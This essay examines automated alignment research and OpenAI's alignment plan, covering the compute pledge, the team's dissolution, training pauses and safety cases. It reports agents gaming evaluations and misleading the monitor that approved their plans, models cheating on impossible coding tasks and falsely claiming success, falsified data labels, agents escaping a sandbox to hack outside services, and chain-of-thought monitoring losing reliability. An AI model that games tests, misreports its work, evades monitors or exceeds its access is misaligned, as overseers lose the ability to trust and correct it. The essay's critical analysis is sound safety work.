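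This is the best evidence so far that success on one set of measurements carries over to others. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the result did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark. Someone had to know each behaviour well enough to assemble several different tests of it. The researchers suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks and leave the search for methods to AI.

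For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each had up to eight hours to propose methods. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the 85% comes from the best method in each run. Anthropic says Claude's best method on deception did 20% better than the best human proposal.

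The researchers do not treat even that as a direct comparison. People could not see a result and try again, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. The result is better evidence of how much easy repetition helps than of who has better ideas. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human proposal, though all of them had read the same survey of earlier research.

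Another experiment resembled one step in OpenAI's chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These figures come from the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, so the experiment lacks the independent check that Petri provided for the small models. The researchers also did not test whether any of the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

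Chen, Wen and Kirchner titled their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's blog, but the paper's title drops "Reliably" and limits the failures to "Well-characterized" ones. The blog version also contrasts an "objective benchmark" with "a fallible human", while the paper contrasts pre-specified evaluations with open-ended human judgement. The paper's narrower wording is more accurate, because fallible humans also write benchmarks.

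### Cheating and false reports

The August researchers searched all 1,601 of the agents' attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

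Models cheat or lie much more often when they face a task they can't complete honestly. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces figures from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.7. Given impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and 12.5% of the time when its instructions told it not to. In the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that the model lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo found no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour.

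Alignment researchers often work on problems that may have no solution, so an automated researcher that tends to claim success anyway has a serious fault. But these experimenters could easily recognise every claim of success as false because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas no one can say in advance whether a new alignment method should work.

Cheating can also make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for the OpenAI model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of the values reliable, so the inconclusive result did not give it false assurance.

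The rates are lower in real use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's examples of such behavior include making up research results.

Newer models have improved on some tests. One of OpenAI's evaluations gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 0% for the newer model. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, notes that Apollo still caught GPT-6 Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a company running 10,000 similar tasks would expect about 17 with false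 labels. Random checks would probably miss most of them, though independent replication might not.

Errors would be harder to contain if they spread from one agent to another, and both Anthropic studies let their agents read one another's findings and reuse one another's code. When the August researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once. A company that isolated its agents to stop errors from spreading might therefore slow its research.

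## The compute pledge, the team's end and OpenAI's conduct since

Even alignment research that people can check could make AI more dangerous if the promise of it led a company to build stronger models sooner. Some readers of OpenAI's 2023 announcement thought this would happen. They believed OpenAI had given itself an excuse to push ahead with very capable AI, because it could now say it needed such a system to protect people from other such systems. They wanted the company to stop making its models more capable until it knew how to align them.

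### Whether an alignment assistant speeds up everything else

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a forum essay about the 2022 version of the plan, makes the argument in more detail. Its author thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build an assistant that helps with alignment research but not with AI research in general. If an assistant can help the alignment team with interpretability, the rest of the company can probably use it to train stronger models. The author also expects an unaligned system to be much easier to build than an aligned one, so the same help should bring the unaligned system closer. The author adds, citing the researcher Nate Soares, that some necessary alignment work may take a long time no matter how many assistants work on it.

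OpenAI could try to build an assistant that was better at alignment than at other AI research, or build a general one and use it only for alignment. The author thought that the second option would take a lot of security and discipline, and that without them commercial pressure would lead a company to use its best research tools for everything.

Leike had raised the problem in March 2022, in a post that the essay quotes. He expected AI to automate machine learning research anyway, as soon as models became capable enough, so building an alignment assistant would not change the overall pace. The essay called this reply strange. If research assistants are already speeding up AI, people may as well use them for alignment, but that doesn't make the speed safe. According to the essay, Leike's optimism made sense only if aligning a system takes little extra time or resources, or if OpenAI would have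 a large lead over its rivals and be willing to let that lead shrink by waiting.

Leike also told AXRP in 2023 that many more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more relative to its size. He said large training runs take months, which would give researchers time to use each automated researcher before its successor was ready. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, he saw no way for people to keep up without automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week.

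His argument depends on what "equally" means. As an invented example, suppose 950 people work on capabilities and 50 on alignment. The table measures output in human workers.

| What automation adds | Capabilities | Alignment | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Everyone gets ten times as much done | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 AI workers for each field | 1,950 | 1,050 | 35% |
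| 10,000 AI workers, with 20% of them on alignment | 8,950 | 2,050 | 19% |

Alignment research catches up with capabilities research if both get the same number of AI workers, but not if AI multiplies everyone's output by the same factor. Even in the first case, capabilities work doubles, which critics object to. AI workers run on chips, so the result depends largely on how a company divides its chips. That made OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power an important part of the plan.

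### What became of the 20%

OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, "over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quoted a person familiar with the team as saying that nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 without breaking the promise.

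The pledged compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. If the total grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new one. Leike told AXRP that the compute was for his team's effort, "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", which left open whether other teams' work would count.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published its weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

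Kahn doesn't say how much compute the team received. His sources were anonymous, and some feared losing equity because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never done this and was changing the terms. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute.

Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. These sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the boardroom fight can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI neglected the pledge even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was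 leading the team.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing the models then in development over theories about how to make future ones safe. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

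This is good evidence that OpenAI gave alignment research a low priority when it competed with other uses of chips, but it is not evidence of false assurance. Kahn's sources complained that the team had too little compute to do its research, not that its findings had misled anyone. More compute would have fixed that shortage, but it could increase the risk that critics fear, a flood of research with errors that nobody notices.

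These events also don't suggest that the alignment plan was driving the company's pace. Before the team existed, a commenter on the forum essay offered a bleak interpretation that they did not fully believe. In this account, perhaps most people at OpenAI were excited about building powerful AI, and the alignment staff had little say over the speed. The staff could at least prepare to automate alignment research, in case a frightening incident later changed the company's culture. The refused requests fit that account fairly well.

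### One researcher for capabilities and alignment

OpenAI has since made the automated alignment researcher part of a broader goal. In autumn 2025, as The Information reported, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that the company had met the first target. It used "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

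By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent may produce much less than a person in the same time.

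People still did much of the difficult work. Agents needed human intervention at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected that as AI took over other tasks, the work it could not do would take up more of its researchers' time and limit the overall pace.

The planned researcher is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment, and OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The forum essay's author had predicted this, doubting that a company could build an assistant for alignment alone. The author also feared that the alignment plan would speed up the rest of AI, but the evidence for that is less clear. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives a competitive reason for automating research, which he believes is the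 only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier.

A company with that motive would probably build an automated researcher even if alignment did not need one. This supports Leike's claim that the technology was coming anyway, at least at OpenAI. But OpenAI cites help with alignment as one reason for the work, and that reason may make the project easier to defend to staff and governments. The published evidence doesn't show how much slower OpenAI would move without it.

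OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. It also wrote that the benefits of automated research did not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement, and that alignment might not keep pace with capabilities.

### Pachocki's case for speed and for restraint

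Pachocki argues in the same essay both for building defences quickly and for slowing down. His best reason for training much smarter models soon is that people will need them for protection against other AI. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have only a short time to secure important systems with the best available models. Later, people may need aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act, or to invent protections against dangers such as engineered pathogens.

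His reasons for slowing down are about how little developers can verify. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company avoids training on that reasoning directly, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. Bowkis and colleagues granted that misalignment is often easy to catch today, but these changes may soon make it harder.

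He also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI. This is a problem for automated alignment, because people may need such a theory before they can trust the AI's work on hard problems. If the AI has to supply the theory, people will need another way to judge whether the theory is right. Pachocki proposes to improve alignment and monitoring alongside the models, and to build up safety cases step by step.

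Kahn accuses Pachocki of circular reasoning for answering the dangers of powerful AI by building more of it. The charge is partly fair, because a model that one company builds for defence gives other companies a reason to build stronger ones, and OpenAI's own agents had just attacked outsiders. But one can consistently think that a company needs defences while its rivals advance and that everyone would be safer if all of them slowed down. Pachocki says he does not think greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, is the right choice for the field as a whole. He wants mandatory safety standards and international coordination, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

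His argument is less useful for deciding what one company should do in the meantime. He warns that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. But he does not say how a company should decide whether the danger of its next model outweighs the protection it would provide. OpenAI had faced a version of that decision weeks earlier.

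### How much the pauses slowed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run code in training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety.

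OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute needed for monitoring, one of the new precautions, at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The percentage happens to match the 2023 pledge, but this compute is used to monitor models at work rather than for alignment research. As of 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

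A separate restriction began on 7 August, when early tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking abilities under OpenAI's internal safety policy. The company allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

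Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of that computing and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thought researchers had probably moved to models they were still free to use, and some staff said the same.

The figures cover a single week, and the shutdown in July had cut training much more sharply. Work on less capable models may also be safer. But restricting one model did little to slow this research as a whole. Leike had hoped that automation would let a company move chips from capabilities to alignment, and a restriction like this frees chips that could be used for alignment. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, but its figures divide computing by model rather than by purpose, so they don't show how much of the freed computing went to alignment.

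Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each delaying or limiting some models, but that neither was stopping. Altman had told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with rival companies. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

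OpenAI is therefore willing to slow down even when this puts it at a disadvantage, which counts against the claim that it will race ahead whatever happens. In each case, though, it was reacting to a problem it could see, either agents getting past their restrictions or a model doing alarmingly well on hacking tests. The critics worry that a model could pass its tests because the research behind them is wrong, in which case OpenAI would see no reason to pause.

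### Safety cases and the evidence behind them

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star", because as AI models become more capable, they change in ways that are hard to predict. In November, it introduced safety cases and began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

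These reviews make the overall safety assessment a formal step in OpenAI's process, so someone now has a clear opportunity to stop a model. But a convincing but wrong safety case would also do more harm than before, since reviewers could approve the model because of it.

Astra reached the public before the November rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the model's "Critical" rating, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra with stronger safeguards within days, less than a month after the first warning. Pachocki called Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

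OpenAI's August and September accounts of its research describe no release that relied on an automated alignment researcher's findings. The company wrote that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But AI supplies some of the evidence they use. In the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August, automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which can alert staff. If the detectors and investigators missed the same kind of misbehaviour, staff would receive no alert and might take that as a sign that the model was safe.
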